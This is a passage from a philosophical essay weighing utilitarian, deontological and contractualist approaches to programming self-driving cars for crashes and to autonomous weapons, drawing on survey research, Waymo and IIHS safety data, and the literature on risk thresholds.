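Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma. Respondents seem to agree that everyone would be better off if all cars minimised casualties, but each has a reason to want a car that puts its own passengers first. A law requiring cars to minimise casualties could resolve the dilemma, but it could also cause deaths by keeping people in cars driven by humans.

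Suppose 10,000 people a year would die on a country's roads if humans did all the driving, and self-driving cars that protect their passengers cause 80% fewer deaths per mile. If these cars did 60% of the driving, 5,200 people would die (4,000 + 1,200). A harm-minimising design might cause 81% fewer deaths per mile, which would save another 60 lives if people used it just as much. But if its share of the driving fell to 59%, 5,221 people would die (4,100 + 1,121), 21 more than with the passenger-protecting cars. The argument depends on self-driving cars being much safer than human drivers, which only fleet safety records can establish.

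The surveys are poor evidence of how many buyers a law would deter. Respondents knew for certain who would die, and they were rating an imaginary purchase. Bonnefon and colleagues themselves say the gap may not persist. Nyholm also expects attitudes to change as people gain experience with the cars, and points out that respondents didn't have to justify their answers. *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption* (2018) urges caution about drawing early conclusions from public surveys. Passengers of a driverless taxi also don't buy the car, and may never learn how its operator has set it.

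Other sources nevertheless report this basic pattern. Sell's master's thesis, *Ethical decision-making in autonomous vehicles* (2023), cites a 2022 study by Joo and Kim for the same split between what people want for themselves and what they want for others. Bracanović, in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, cites a poll in which 64% of respondents would sacrifice a child to save themselves. A virtual-driving experiment, *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (2017), instead found mostly utilitarian choices, but it tested how people steer in a simulator rather than which car they would buy.

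Carmakers cannot simply give buyers what they want, either. In 2016 Christoph von Hugo of Mercedes said that its self-driving cars would always put their occupants first. After an outcry, he retracted the statement. Nyholm suggests that the critics may not have pictured themselves as Mercedes owners.

### Judging policies and withholding data

If harm-minimising cars put buyers off, a utilitarian can recommend cars that protect their owners instead. Nyholm imagines a "clever utilitarian" who does so because more people would then give up human-driven cars. He points out that the answer depends on who is choosing. Swerving onto the pavement may be best in a particular crash, but a manufacturer may save more lives by selling a car that brakes in its lane. Nyholm also considers a car that is sold with a promise to protect its passengers but is programmed to minimise harm anyway. A utilitarian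 regulator would have good reason to forbid this, because the first crash investigation would expose the lie and people would stop trusting the cars.

Utilitarians can judge policies instead of single manoeuvres without changing the content of their theory. They now apply it to manufacturers and regulators, who must still count everyone's well-being equally when they compare policies, but can give the car a cost function that weights some people's well-being more heavily. Pedestrians may reasonably resent this, because they bear extra risk so that other people will agree to buy safer cars.

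Other critics want to keep certain facts out of the calculation. In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by the German transport minister ruled out any distinction by age, sex, or physical or mental condition in an unavoidable crash. But the car's planning software has to recognise that a pedestrian is a child, because children run into the road without looking. So the ban should stop the software from using these traits to weigh people's lives or estimate their chances of surviving being hit, but still let it use them to predict how people will move.

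Bracanović offers a utilitarian reason for withholding personal data from cars. He imagines a compulsory program that takes account of people's health, age, profession, number of children and criminal record. People would find this profiling intimidating. If a machine-learning system made the choices, they could be very hard to explain to the public, and suspicions of corruption and discrimination would grow.

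Whether the ban is utilitarian depends on the reason for it. Someone who supports it only to prevent fear and abuse would lift it if the data were accurate and safe from misuse and the public was not worried. Someone who would keep it even then believes that people have a right to equal treatment whatever the consequences, and has added a constraint to utilitarianism. The German commission seems to believe in such a right. Bracanović describes its premises as mainly deontological, and the commission also held that human lives must not be "offset" against each other.

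### One setting for everyone, or a knob?

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued in 2017 that the state should make one setting mandatory. Bracanović quotes the maxim they wanted it to follow: "Minimize the harm for all people affected!" They argued that letting people choose their own settings would create a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone does what is best for themselves and everyone ends up worse off.

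Suppose everyone has a self-driving car, and each person's yearly risk of dying on the road is 10 in a million if all the cars minimise harm. If one person switches to a selfish setting, her own risk falls to 8. If everyone switches, everyone's risk rises to 14, and anyone who then switched back alone would face a risk of 16. So each person is safer with the selfish setting whatever the others do, and they all end up with a risk of 14 instead of 10.

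Contissa and colleagues propose letting the passenger choose with an "ethical knob" that has altruistic, impartial and egoistic settings. In a version with continuous settings, the passenger's life has a weight x between 0 and 1, and each other person's life has the weight 1 − x. For each manoeuvre, the car multiplies each person's risk of death by the weight of their life and adds up the results. It then picks the manoeuvre with the lowest total.

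Turning this knob can produce any of the three manoeuvres in the pedestrian scene. At the impartial setting of 0.5, the car drives onto the pavement. Below about 0.38, it swerves into the oncoming lane, which is the most dangerous option for the passenger but the safest for the others as a group. Above about 0.94, where the passenger counts for as much as 17 strangers, it brakes in its lane and leaves the pedestrian with a 0.30 risk of death. A strict utilitarian would object to the altruistic setting as well as the selfish one, because swerving into the oncoming lane leads to more deaths in total than driving onto the pavement.

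Part of the case for the knob is legal. A driver who stays on course and kills pedestrians to save her own life can often plead necessity. Programmers are in no danger, so in many legal systems it is doubtful whether they could use that defence, but a passenger who has set the knob might still be able to. Contissa and colleagues expect selfish passengers to pay more for insurance, and they want legislators or courts to limit how selfish a setting can be. If x is 0.95, for example, a car would kill a pedestrian for certain rather than expose its passenger to a 10% risk of death, because the weighted harms are 0.05 and 0.095.

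The philosopher Patrick Lin called adjustable settings a "terrible idea" because some people might choose their settings on racist grounds. Nyholm suggests a compromise in which every car stays within common limits, but people may choose settings that are more altruistic than the rules require.

Gogoll and Müller's rule is utilitarian, but they defend it by arguing that people should accept it because it improves their own chances of survival. Nyholm objects that after a fatal crash people will want a moral justification, not an appeal to self-interest. A utilitarian can support the rule because it saves lives, but would have to oppose it if it kept so many people in human-driven cars that more died overall.

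Bracanović rejects both the knob and the mandatory setting, and wants cars to have no programmed rules for choosing between lives. He compares the mandatory setting to a surgeon killing one patient to save five others with the organs, which most utilitarians reject because people would become afraid of hospitals. Bracanović thinks they should reject the mandatory setting too, because it would sacrifice anyone who was outnumbered, and people would live in fear of the cars.

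He concedes that the mandatory setting would lead to the fewest deaths, and says his argument about fear is conceptual, not empirical. People already walk beside traffic that kills more or less at random, and it is not obvious that they would be more afraid of cars that killed fewer of them. They might be if cars mounted the pavement, where they expect to be safe. A utilitarian could ban that manoeuvre if the reassurance were worth the extra 30 deaths per thousand such crashes. As Hübner and White argued, a car without ethical rules will still react somehow. If it always brakes in its lane, it has the highest expected number of deaths in the table.

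### Comparing the theories in a simulation

In 2015 Wesley Kumfer and Richard Burgess used a computer simulation to compare how utilitarianism, virtue ethics and respect for persons, a Kantian approach, would handle unavoidable crashes. Their work was an early attempt to find out whether such theories could be programmed into a car, but such simulations can't show which theory is right. If theories are scored by the number of deaths, a program designed to minimise deaths should win as long as its probabilities are accurate. A Kantian already knows that her principles will sometimes lead to more deaths, so this result would not change her mind. Sell, who counts computer simulations among the evidence for a mandatory utilitarian setting, would need to argue separately that the number of deaths is the right measure.

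The programs may also be poor versions of the theories. *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making* (2022) compares two algorithms. The one it attributes to Kant keeps the car on its course whatever lies ahead. The utilitarian one takes the path with the least severe injuries, even if that sacrifices the occupants. It estimates severity from how far the vehicle crumples and how fast the vehicle hits a pedestrian. But a Kantian would expect a driver to steer round a pedestrian if she could do so safely, and Kant never held that a driver who stays on course does no wrong.

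The utilitarian algorithm is incomplete too, because it covers only the immediate crash. It leaves out motorcyclists who stop wearing helmets and buyers who decide to keep driving themselves, though either effect could outweigh the lives the algorithm saves.

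## If machines kill fewer people, does that settle the matter?

Utilitarians can also argue for both kinds of machine without deciding how a car should behave in any particular crash. If self-driving cars kill fewer people than human drivers do, and autonomous weapons kill fewer civilians than soldiers do, then using them saves lives. Slotkin (2026) makes this case for cars in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*. About 115 Americans die on an average day in crashes involving human drivers. Slotkin argues that people who accept those deaths but expect flawless machines are holding back a technology that would prevent many such deaths.

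### The robotaxi record

The most detailed figures come from Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. By the end of June 2026, Waymo reports, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company estimates how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance, and compares its own record with that benchmark:

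| Type of crash | Reduction | Crashes avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 95% | 55 |
| Any injury | 82% | 841 |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 93% | 87 |
| Injury crash with a cyclist | 86% | 56 |
| Injury crash with a motorcyclist | 82% | 36 |

To build the benchmark, Waymo takes police records from the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. Police never hear about roughly a third of injury crashes between human drivers, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for them. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about three quarters.

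Waymo has an obvious interest in these results, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, reached a similar conclusion by another method. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the reports of 736 crashes involving self-driving cars from several companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each one. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo's rate of crashes judged reportable was 68% below that of human drivers in the same areas. It was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and 3% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

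Injury crashes fell by 81% in this study, partly because nearly half of the Waymos that crashed had nobody inside. Putting fewer people at risk is a benefit, but Teoh and colleagues warn that robotaxis could cancel it by adding traffic. If a robotaxi has 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, it can drive about five miles for each human-driven mile it replaces before injuries rise. A robotaxi trip that replaces a bus ride, however, adds a little danger because it takes no human driver off the road.

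Waymo's researchers have also published comparisons in a scientific journal. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers the first 56.7 million miles. Waymo reports that the researchers found 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, and no significant increase in any of eleven types of crash.

These results may not hold for other companies, most of which don't publish how far their cars drive. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every company that reports crashes to the American regulator, but without mileage data it can compare only the mix of crash types, not how often crashes happen.

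### Deaths are harder to count

Waymo says its cars have not yet driven far enough to show a statistically significant difference in deaths. Human drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, Koopman calculates that a fleet would have to drive 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show, with 95% confidence, that it is no worse than human drivers. A fleet that crashed at the human rate would have only a 5% chance of driving that far without one (e⁻³ ≈ 0.05). If the fleet has one fatal crash, the required distance rises to about 475 million miles.

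Koopman expected Waymo to need some 20 years, but he assumed 50,000 rides a week. Waymo has since grown. It drove about 215 million miles in the 17 months to June 2026, and at that pace its total would pass 475 million in late 2027. The distance needed also depends on the fatal crash rate for human drivers. Based on Teoh and colleagues' data, that rate is about 2.2 vehicles in fatal crashes per 100 million miles on the city roads they studied. Measured against it, fewer than 140 million miles without a fatal crash would be enough.

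A robotaxi can be involved in a fatal crash without being at fault. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a car in Dallas struck a man and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane. A comparison that ignores fault has to count his death, just as it counts deaths in crashes involving blameless human drivers.

The 95% reduction in crashes with serious injury or death probably means that deaths have fallen too. If they had not, Waymo's serious crashes would have to be about twenty times as likely to be fatal as those of human drivers.

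### Was it right to start early?

In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, simulated many possible futures to compare introducing self-driving cars when they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. According to Waymo's summary, they found that deploying the cars earlier could prevent more harm.

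In a country with 10,000 road deaths a year, self-driving cars that did half the driving and were 10% safer than human drivers would prevent 500 deaths a year. If five years of experience made them 80% safer than human drivers, they would then prevent 4,000 a year. Over ten years they would prevent 22,500 deaths, while a country that spent those years waiting for cars that were 80% safer would prevent none.

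The advantage depends on people continuing to accept the cars. If a scandal leads the first country to ban them after three years and readmit them only after year thirteen, it prevents 1,500 deaths before the ban. The cautious country prevents 12,000 in years eleven to thirteen.

Something like this happened to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed under a Cruise robotaxi. Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) reports that the robotaxi then dragged her 20 feet to the kerb, where a human driver would probably have stopped. Regulators concluded that Cruise had not been fully truthful about the incident, and General Motors closed the company in December 2024.

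Waymo's cars did improve while carrying passengers, which supports one part of Kalra and Groves's argument. But they are now far more than 10% safer than human drivers, so the choice Kalra and Groves modelled no longer applies to Waymo. Their argument matters more for new companies, but a regulator cannot tell whether a new company's cars are 10% safer without mileage figures, which most operators do not share.

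### Safer than whom?

Waymo's benchmark includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so Teoh and colleagues say that beating it does not make a robotaxi "safe". The benchmark compares the cars with how people actually drive, not with how well they could drive.

A utilitarian needs to know what would have happened without the robotaxi. It prevents more harm than average if it takes home a drunk man who would otherwise have driven, and less if it replaces a careful taxi driver. Waymo says there are no public data on taxi drivers' crash rates that would allow a comparison. The age of the human-driven car seems to matter little. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven vehicles in general and 90% fewer than recent models.

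A city could also save lives by lowering speed limits or catching more drunk drivers. Waymo replies that cities needn't choose, because private investors pay for its cars. That is a good answer as long as cities don't use robotaxis as a reason to put off the other measures.

### Soldiers without fear or anger

The roboticist Ronald Arkin makes a similar argument for weapons. Soldiers who are frightened, exhausted or enraged by a friend's death sometimes kill civilians or prisoners. A machine has no such feelings. It also doesn't need to protect itself, so it could hold its fire until it was clear whether a man was armed. A soldier who waited that long might die. Arkin doesn't expect much from reforming soldiers, because armies have slaughtered civilians for so long. He has designed software, an "ethical governor", to block unlawful attacks, and thinks the machines only have to be better than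 people, not perfect.

Umbrello, Torres and De Bellis (2019) go further in *The Future of War*, arguing that machines should replace all human soldiers on the battlefield once they can follow the laws of war reliably. This is because they think people reason badly under stress and often make up their reasons afterwards, while a machine doesn't tire and keeps to its rules. They also assume that wars will continue and that governments will keep developing autonomous weapons regardless of what philosophers say. They therefore oppose a blanket ban and would prohibit only the autonomous weapons that can't reliably follow the laws of war. They concede that the weapons of 2019 couldn't reliably tell combatants from civilians.

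Their evidence is mostly indirect, such as studies of how fatigue worsens soldiers' aim and reports that computerised weapons are more accurate. But good aim protects civilians only if the weapon has picked a lawful target. A direct test would compare attacks by soldiers and by machines in similar conditions, with an independent count of the civilians killed in each, but armies have reasons to keep such figures secret. Missile interceptors have been in use for a long time, but their record can't replace this comparison because they mostly fire at objects in places without civilians. The partly autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza don't offer a clean test either, because people still make some of the decisions.

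Arkin's argument also works best for crimes that soldiers commit on their own initiative. Governments have ordered many massacres, and soldiers have sometimes refused to take part. A machine would carry out such an order unless its makers had built in a restriction that the government couldn't remove.

### More attacks and more wars

Even if autonomous weapons wrongfully kill fewer civilians per attack than soldiers do, they may kill more in total. Suppose soldiers carry out 100 attacks and wrongfully kill one civilian in 4 of them. Autonomous weapons halve that rate to 2 in 100. But they are cheap and put none of the government's own soldiers in danger, so the government orders 300 attacks, and 6 civilians die. Halving the rate reduces deaths only if the number of attacks less than doubles.

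A utilitarian has to count combatants' deaths as well. If each attack kills one enemy fighter, and 10 attackers also die in the 100 attacks by soldiers, 114 people die in those attacks and 306 in the attacks by machines. The additional deaths could still be justified if the extra 200 attacks stopped a massacre or ended the war much sooner. A utilitarian can't tell from a lower error rate whether they would.

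Umbrello and colleagues grant that autonomous weapons would be cheap, effective, precise and expendable, and that this could spread them widely and make governments quicker to use force. They also note that the United States used drones more and more often against groups such as Islamic State. That is some evidence that governments readily use weapons that don't endanger their own troops, but it doesn't show that governments start more wars, because some drone strikes may have replaced bombing raids or ground assaults.

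Their main reply is that autonomous weapons could prevent wars by making retaliation certain, and might replace nuclear weapons as a deterrent. Their example is a swarm that would poison the enemy's streams and burn its farms. But the laws of war forbid poisoning water and destroying the food civilians live on, so the law-abiding machines they recommend couldn't carry out the threat.

Proliferation creates a similar difficulty. A treaty that permits only weapons designed to comply with the law has to distinguish them from other weapons, but the difference may lie entirely in the software. A militia that captures or copies a permitted weapon could remove the legal restrictions from its software and keep its accurate aim.

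Machines that share software also tend to fail together. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymos treated dark traffic lights as four-way stops and sometimes sent remote staff requests to confirm that it was safe to go. The requests came in faster than staff could answer, and cars stood still at junctions across the city. Slotkin points out that nobody was hurt and that the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions. More worryingly, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, Waymos in Atlanta and Austin had driven past school buses stopped with their red lights flashing. Waymo corrected the software in November 2025, but most of the incidents reported to the American road safety regulator happened after that, and a year later the regulator opened an inquiry covering 2,895 cars. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions.

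Shared errors don't necessarily change the expected number of deaths. A flaw that kills 60 people in one war out of ten and nobody in the other nine kills as many people on average as errors that kill 6 in every war. But after five wars without a death, the flawed weapon would look perfect. An enemy who discovered the flaw could also trigger it.

A burst of mistaken attacks might start a larger war, especially if the other side's machines respond before any commander can find out what happened. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported it as a false alarm. An automatic response would have left him no time to question the warning. If autonomous weapons spared 100 civilians in a border conflict but raised the chance of a war with 50,000 deaths by one percentage point, the added risk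 would equal 500 expected deaths, five times the number of lives saved. Nobody can estimate such a probability with much confidence, so the utilitarian case for autonomous weapons is far more speculative than the case for Waymo's cars.

### Who bears the remaining risk?

People who reject the aggregate argument usually agree that the number of deaths matters, but they deny that a lower total is enough to justify a policy to everyone it puts at risk. Suppose traffic in a city kills 70 people in cars and 30 pedestrians a year, and self-driving cars change these numbers to 20 and 40. The city has 40 fewer deaths, but walking has become a third more dangerous. A pedestrian can object that she has been put at greater risk to make people in cars safer, and pointing to the lower total doesn't answer that objection.

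Waymo's figures suggest that its cars don't shift risk in this way, since injury crashes with pedestrians and cyclists have fallen at least as much as injury crashes overall. Teoh and colleagues couldn't confirm this for cyclists. They found only three relevant crashes with cyclists, so the rate could plausibly be anywhere from 62% lower than that of human drivers to nearly four times as high.

The objection is stronger against autonomous weapons. A government that replaces soldiers with machines protects its own citizens. If it then attacks more often, the additional victims are mostly foreigners, who had no say in the policy and may gain nothing from it. Some critics also believe that letting a machine choose whom to kill is an affront to human dignity. If so, a lower death toll couldn't make it right.

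The total also leaves out how each person came to be harmed. If a Waymo hit a child who was getting off a school bus, her parents could complain that the company had known about the fault for a year. Telling them that its cars had avoided 841 injury crashes elsewhere would not answer that complaint. A utilitarian would want the fault repaired too, but would keep the cars on the road in the meantime if withdrawing them caused more injuries. Someone who thinks the company has a duty to each child not to expose her to a danger it knows how to prevent might withdraw them anyway, or at least keep them away from school bus routes.

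## Can rules of duty guide a car that imposes risks on everyone?

Deontologists can easily say that nobody may run down a pedestrian to save time, but it is harder for them to say what the same duty requires of a car that will almost certainly hit nobody. Human drivers have about one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so at that rate a ten-mile trip has about a one-in-ten-million chance of ending in a death.

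*Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer, 2010) asks how an absolute duty, which no benefit can outweigh, should apply when the outcome is uncertain. If the duty forbids any act that might kill, nobody can drive, or do much else. If it forbids only acts that are certain to kill, it almost never applies, because even a driver who aims at a pedestrian might miss. The remaining option is to set a risk threshold above which no benefit can justify the act.

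Appealing to intentions rarely removes the need to choose a figure. According to the doctrine of double effect, harm that someone foresees as a side effect can be permissible even when the same harm would not be if it were intended as an end or a means. Carmakers foresee deaths without intending them, so the doctrine doesn't rule out driving. It does count against ramming Keeling's skidding motorcyclist, because hitting him is the means of saving the crowd. But few of a car's choices use anyone as a means. In the earlier crash scene, a car that mounts the pavement would avoid the pedestrian even if the bystander there jumped clear. Her death would therefore be a side effect, and a deontologist still has to decide how much risk of it is acceptable.

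### Where does the threshold come from?

Any particular threshold looks arbitrary. If a good enough reason can justify a 9.9% chance of killing someone, it is odd that no reason could justify a 10.1% chance. In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney uses stochastic dominance to derive a threshold instead of picking one. One option stochastically dominates another if, for every level of value, it is at least as likely to turn out that well or better, and for some level it is more likely.

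His example is a man with a ticket to a big game who may have promised to spend the afternoon painting a friend's house. Keeping a promise would be the best outcome and breaking one the worst. If he never promised, going to the game is better than painting. Painting dominates when the chance that he promised is at least 50%. At exactly 50%, each option has a 50% chance of turning out at least as well as going to the game without breaking a promise, and painting is more likely both to reach the best outcome and to avoid the worst. At 49%, the game has a 51% chance of turning out at least that well and painting only 49%, so the argument no longer rules out the game.

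That threshold is far too high when lives are at stake. Nobody in the crash scene faces a risk of death above 0.30, so it would allow all three manoeuvres. Tarsney agrees that a judge can't ignore a 49% chance that the defendant is innocent. He leaves deontologists free to adopt a stricter limit, but they would need a separate argument for it. He also concedes that if the limit depends on how serious the wrong is, deontologists come under pressure to weigh expected harms, much as utilitarians do.

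### Small risks add up

*Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith, 2006) raises a problem for any threshold on the chance that a person is innocent. Two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and a marksman can stop them only by shooting them. He may kill a deliberate attacker but not someone who is unaware of the danger, and he can't tell which they are. If each skier's chance of being innocent is just below the threshold, he may shoot each one, considered alone. But the chance that at least one is innocent is above the threshold, so he may not shoot both.

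The same thing happens with a car. Suppose the threshold is 0.10 and the car makes two emergency manoeuvres, each with a 0.08 chance of killing a different person. Each manoeuvre is below the threshold, but the chance that at least one person dies is 1 − (0.92 × 0.92), or about 0.15.

The problem is much worse for a fleet. At one death per 100 million miles, a fleet that drives a billion miles will kill about ten people, and the chance that it kills nobody is about 1 in 22,000. The risk on any single trip is far below any sensible threshold, yet the company that releases the software can be almost certain that someone will die.

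Tarsney replies that deontologists should judge each choice separately. They already refuse to tell one lie now to avoid telling five later, so they have no reason to add up risks across separate choices. On this view the marksman may shoot both skiers. He may even shoot both with one bullet, provided he could have shot them separately. But if the single bullet is his only option, that single choice is too risky, and he must let twenty people die. Tarsney admits that this result is very counterintuitive.

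Tarsney accepts this because the alternatives seem worse to him. Most people would let someone take a 1% risk of killing an innocent person to save ten others. If so, a thousand people may each take that risk separately, although it is then 99.996% certain that at least one innocent person will die. It is hard to see why one person may not take the same thousand risks over a lifetime, all at once, or by pressing a single button. A few more steps lead to the conclusion that someone may kill ten innocent people, knowing their names, to save ten thousand. An absolutist has to reject one of these steps, and Tarsney would reject the step from many separate choices to a single choice.

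Suppose a rule of duty permits choices that carry a tiny risk of killing someone but forbids choices that are nearly certain to. A company that can update each car in its fleet separately may then release new software, because each of its thousands of choices carries only a tiny risk, while a company that can only update all its cars together may not, because its single choice is nearly certain to kill someone. Pedestrians face the same danger from both companies, so the number of choices is a poor basis for treating them differently.

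Adding up the risks an agent has already taken doesn't work either. Huemer points out that under this rule, a juror who once convicted someone despite a 4% chance of innocence would need stronger proof at her next trial. Likewise, a fleet would have to drive more and more cautiously as it covered more miles, even if the roads stayed the same.

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008) give a better reply in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*. They base the duty on what each individual is entitled to object to. The two people the car endangers face a risk of 0.08 each, and nobody faces 0.15. If the fleet's ten deaths are spread evenly over a city of five million, each resident has a two-in-a-million chance of being killed. The limit has to cover a person's total risk over some period, such as a year, because someone who crosses a busy junction every day meets these cars thousands of times.

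Huemer shows that a limit of this kind can lead to terrible choices. Suppose the limit is 10%, and a soldier can end a just war in two ways. He can shoot a man who has a 10.1% chance of being a civilian, or he can have a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million people. Each inhabitant of the ten cities faces only a 10% risk, so the limit permits destroying a city but forbids shooting the man. A car would face a smaller version of this choice if it had to expose either one bystander to a 10.1% risk or each of twenty people at a bus stop to a 10% risk. A sensible limit must allow exceptions when keeping to it would do far more harm, so it cannot be absolute.

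### What each person could accept

A limit on risk also doesn't explain why anyone should accept the risks below it. Contractualists, who follow T. M. Scanlon, hold that an act is right if the agent can justify it to every individual affected. They deny that small benefits to many people can together outweigh a grave loss to one. Johann Frick has extended this idea to risk, and Rüger (2018) explains Frick's view with an example about vaccines in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*.

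Frick considers a virus that will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each child with a paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death, so about a thousand will die. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the first vaccine is worth 8 to each child and the second is worth 9.99 on average. Frick chooses the second, because the doctors can tell every family that they did what was best for their child. He would reject a vaccine that was certain to fail a thousand children whose names the doctors knew, because those children could object beforehand.

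A robotaxi company can offer the same justification if its cars make everyone safer, including people who never ride in them. Making everyone safer is a more demanding standard than reducing total deaths. The European Commission's expert group on the ethics of these vehicles asked for something similar in 2020. Its minimum requirement, according to *Ethics of automated vehicles*, was that the cars should not cause more physical harm to their users or to other road users than conventional driving does.

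People differ in how much risk they will accept. Scharding (2021), in *Contractualism and risk preferences*, objects that some people could therefore reasonably reject the risk thresholds that such contractualist theories imply. For example, a very cautious parent might prefer the paralysed leg.

Some people also bear a risk without getting anything in return. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, discusses Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies but lives under a flight path. Ten million people are in his position, each with a one-in-a-million lifetime chance of being hit by debris, so about ten of them will be hit. Frick's approach allows the flights, because each farmer's risk is tiny compared with the benefits to each passenger. But if debris takes off Jeb's arm, Endörfer argues, this approach can only explain why he should be compensated for the risk,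 not for the injury. If losing an arm calls for a million dollars, Jeb would get one dollar. A pedestrian who never uses robotaxis is in a similar position, so a company that wants to justify its cars to her should at least guarantee full compensation if one of them injures her.

Rüger thinks Frick's approach makes too much depend on what the decision-maker knows. Suppose a villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes, one thin and 25 thick. He will shoot either at the thin box, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, disfiguring the people inside but not killing them. If you can see that Zeta is in the thin box, contractualists agree that you should save her, since she has by far the most to lose. But suppose the boxes are opaque, and that an unharmed life is worth 10 and a disfigured one 9.5. Each hostage now has a 1-in-26 chance of being in the thin box, so shooting at the thin box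 is worth 9.62 to each of them and shooting at the others 9.52. Frick would therefore have to let the villain kill whoever is in the thin box.

Engineers choose how a car will behave before they know whom it will endanger, and its cameras pick out that person only later. Kamm's ambulance raised the same difficulty. Frick would judge the policy by everyone's prospects beforehand, while Rüger would judge it by the complaints people can be expected to have afterwards. Someone killed by a car has a stronger complaint than anyone who would have to walk if driving were banned, so Rüger's approach seems to rule out driving altogether. Endörfer, who also prefers to judge afterwards, argues that this approach is less restrictive than critics think, partly because compensation can reduce victims' complaints. Compensation does less, however, for someone who is killed than for someone who loses an arm.

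*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes a compromise in which complaints are discounted for objective chance but not for mere ignorance. Zeta is already in the thin box, so her complaint counts in full whether or not anyone can see her. But when engineers release software, who will step into the road years later may be undetermined in a more objective sense.

### Who was already in danger?

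A policy can improve everyone's prospects and still be wrong. In *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars*, Hübner and White recall John Harris's "survival lottery". Everyone gets a number, and whenever one person's organs could save two or more patients, a computer draws a number and doctors kill the person who holds it. The lottery improves each person's chance of survival, but few people would accept it. Hübner and White point out that Gogoll and Müller also defend harm-minimising cars by arguing that they improve each person's chance of survival. Frick's approach seems vulnerable to the same example.

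Hübner and White blame the failure to distinguish people involved in an impending crash, who have a claim to help, from uninvolved people, who have a right to be left alone. The distinction goes back to Foot, who compared the organ-stealing surgeon with a doctor who can give a scarce drug either to one patient who needs all of it or to five who need a fifth each. The doctor may save the five because all six patients need help, but the surgeon's victim needed none before the surgeon attacked. Similarly, if a car can't avoid everyone in its path, it may save as many of them as possible, but steering at someone who was safe needs a much stronger justification.

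In the crash scene, the pedestrian in the road and the car's passenger are involved, while the bystander and the oncoming driver are not. A deontologist might forbid the car to shift any risk onto uninvolved people, or might allow a risk of up to 0.10 to each of them and then choose the manoeuvre with the least total harm:

| Rule | Manoeuvre | Deaths in 1,000 such crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Least total harm | Swerve onto the pavement | 150 |
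| At most 0.10 risk to any uninvolved person, then least total harm | Swerve into the oncoming lane | 180 |
| No added risk to uninvolved people | Brake in lane | 310 |

The strict ban leads to 160 more deaths than the utilitarian rule, and the limit leads to 30 more. Under the limit, small errors in estimating risk can also change what the car does. If it estimated the bystander's risk at 0.09 instead of 0.12, it would mount the pavement after all.

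Huemer prefers to give the duty a large but finite weight and multiply it by the probability of breaking it. Lazar's *In dubious battle* also rejects a fixed threshold for killing, and Tarsney reports that Lazar's other work uses finite weights. If risks to uninvolved people count double, the totals in the crash scene are 0.27 for the pavement, 0.26 for the oncoming lane and 0.31 for braking, so the car swerves into the oncoming lane. If they count triple, it brakes. The choice no longer depends on whether one person's risk crosses an arbitrary limit, but someone has to choose the weight.

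Tarsney thinks this gives up most of what is distinctive about deontology. It still differs from utilitarianism in one important way, because it matters whom the car endangers as well as how many. But if a life has any finite weight, enough small benefits can outweigh it. The US government treats about 700,000 hours of delay as equivalent to one death. At that rate, saving a minute on each of 84 million trips would justify an uninvolved person's death even if that death counted double. Many people become deontologists to rule out such trades.

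It can also be hard to say who is involved. The oncoming driver has chosen to take part in traffic, unlike someone standing on the pavement, so she may have a weaker right to be left alone. The distinction between involved and uninvolved people also depends on what would happen if the car did nothing, but it isn't obvious what doing nothing means for a planner that computes a new path several times a second. Engineers could treat braking in the lane as the baseline, but they would then in effect be deciding who counts as uninvolved.

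The German ethics commission of 2017 included the distinction in its rules. It forbade cars to select victims by personal traits and said that people who help create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who do not. The same rule allowed general programming that reduces the number of injuries. These two parts are compatible if they apply at different stages. A manufacturer may choose the braking system that injures the fewest people overall, but its cars may not steer at a bystander to spare a larger number of people in the road. The commission also thought that engineers could not program a car to settle real dilemmas between one life and another in a way that was beyond ethical doubt.

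Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving includes only part of this. It requires an accident-avoidance system that is designed to prevent and reduce harm, gives human life priority over other interests, and does not weigh lives by personal characteristics. The law does not explicitly ban sacrificing uninvolved people, so a manufacturer has to decide how the duty to reduce harm applies when the least harmful manoeuvre endangers a bystander.

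### Sharing out the danger

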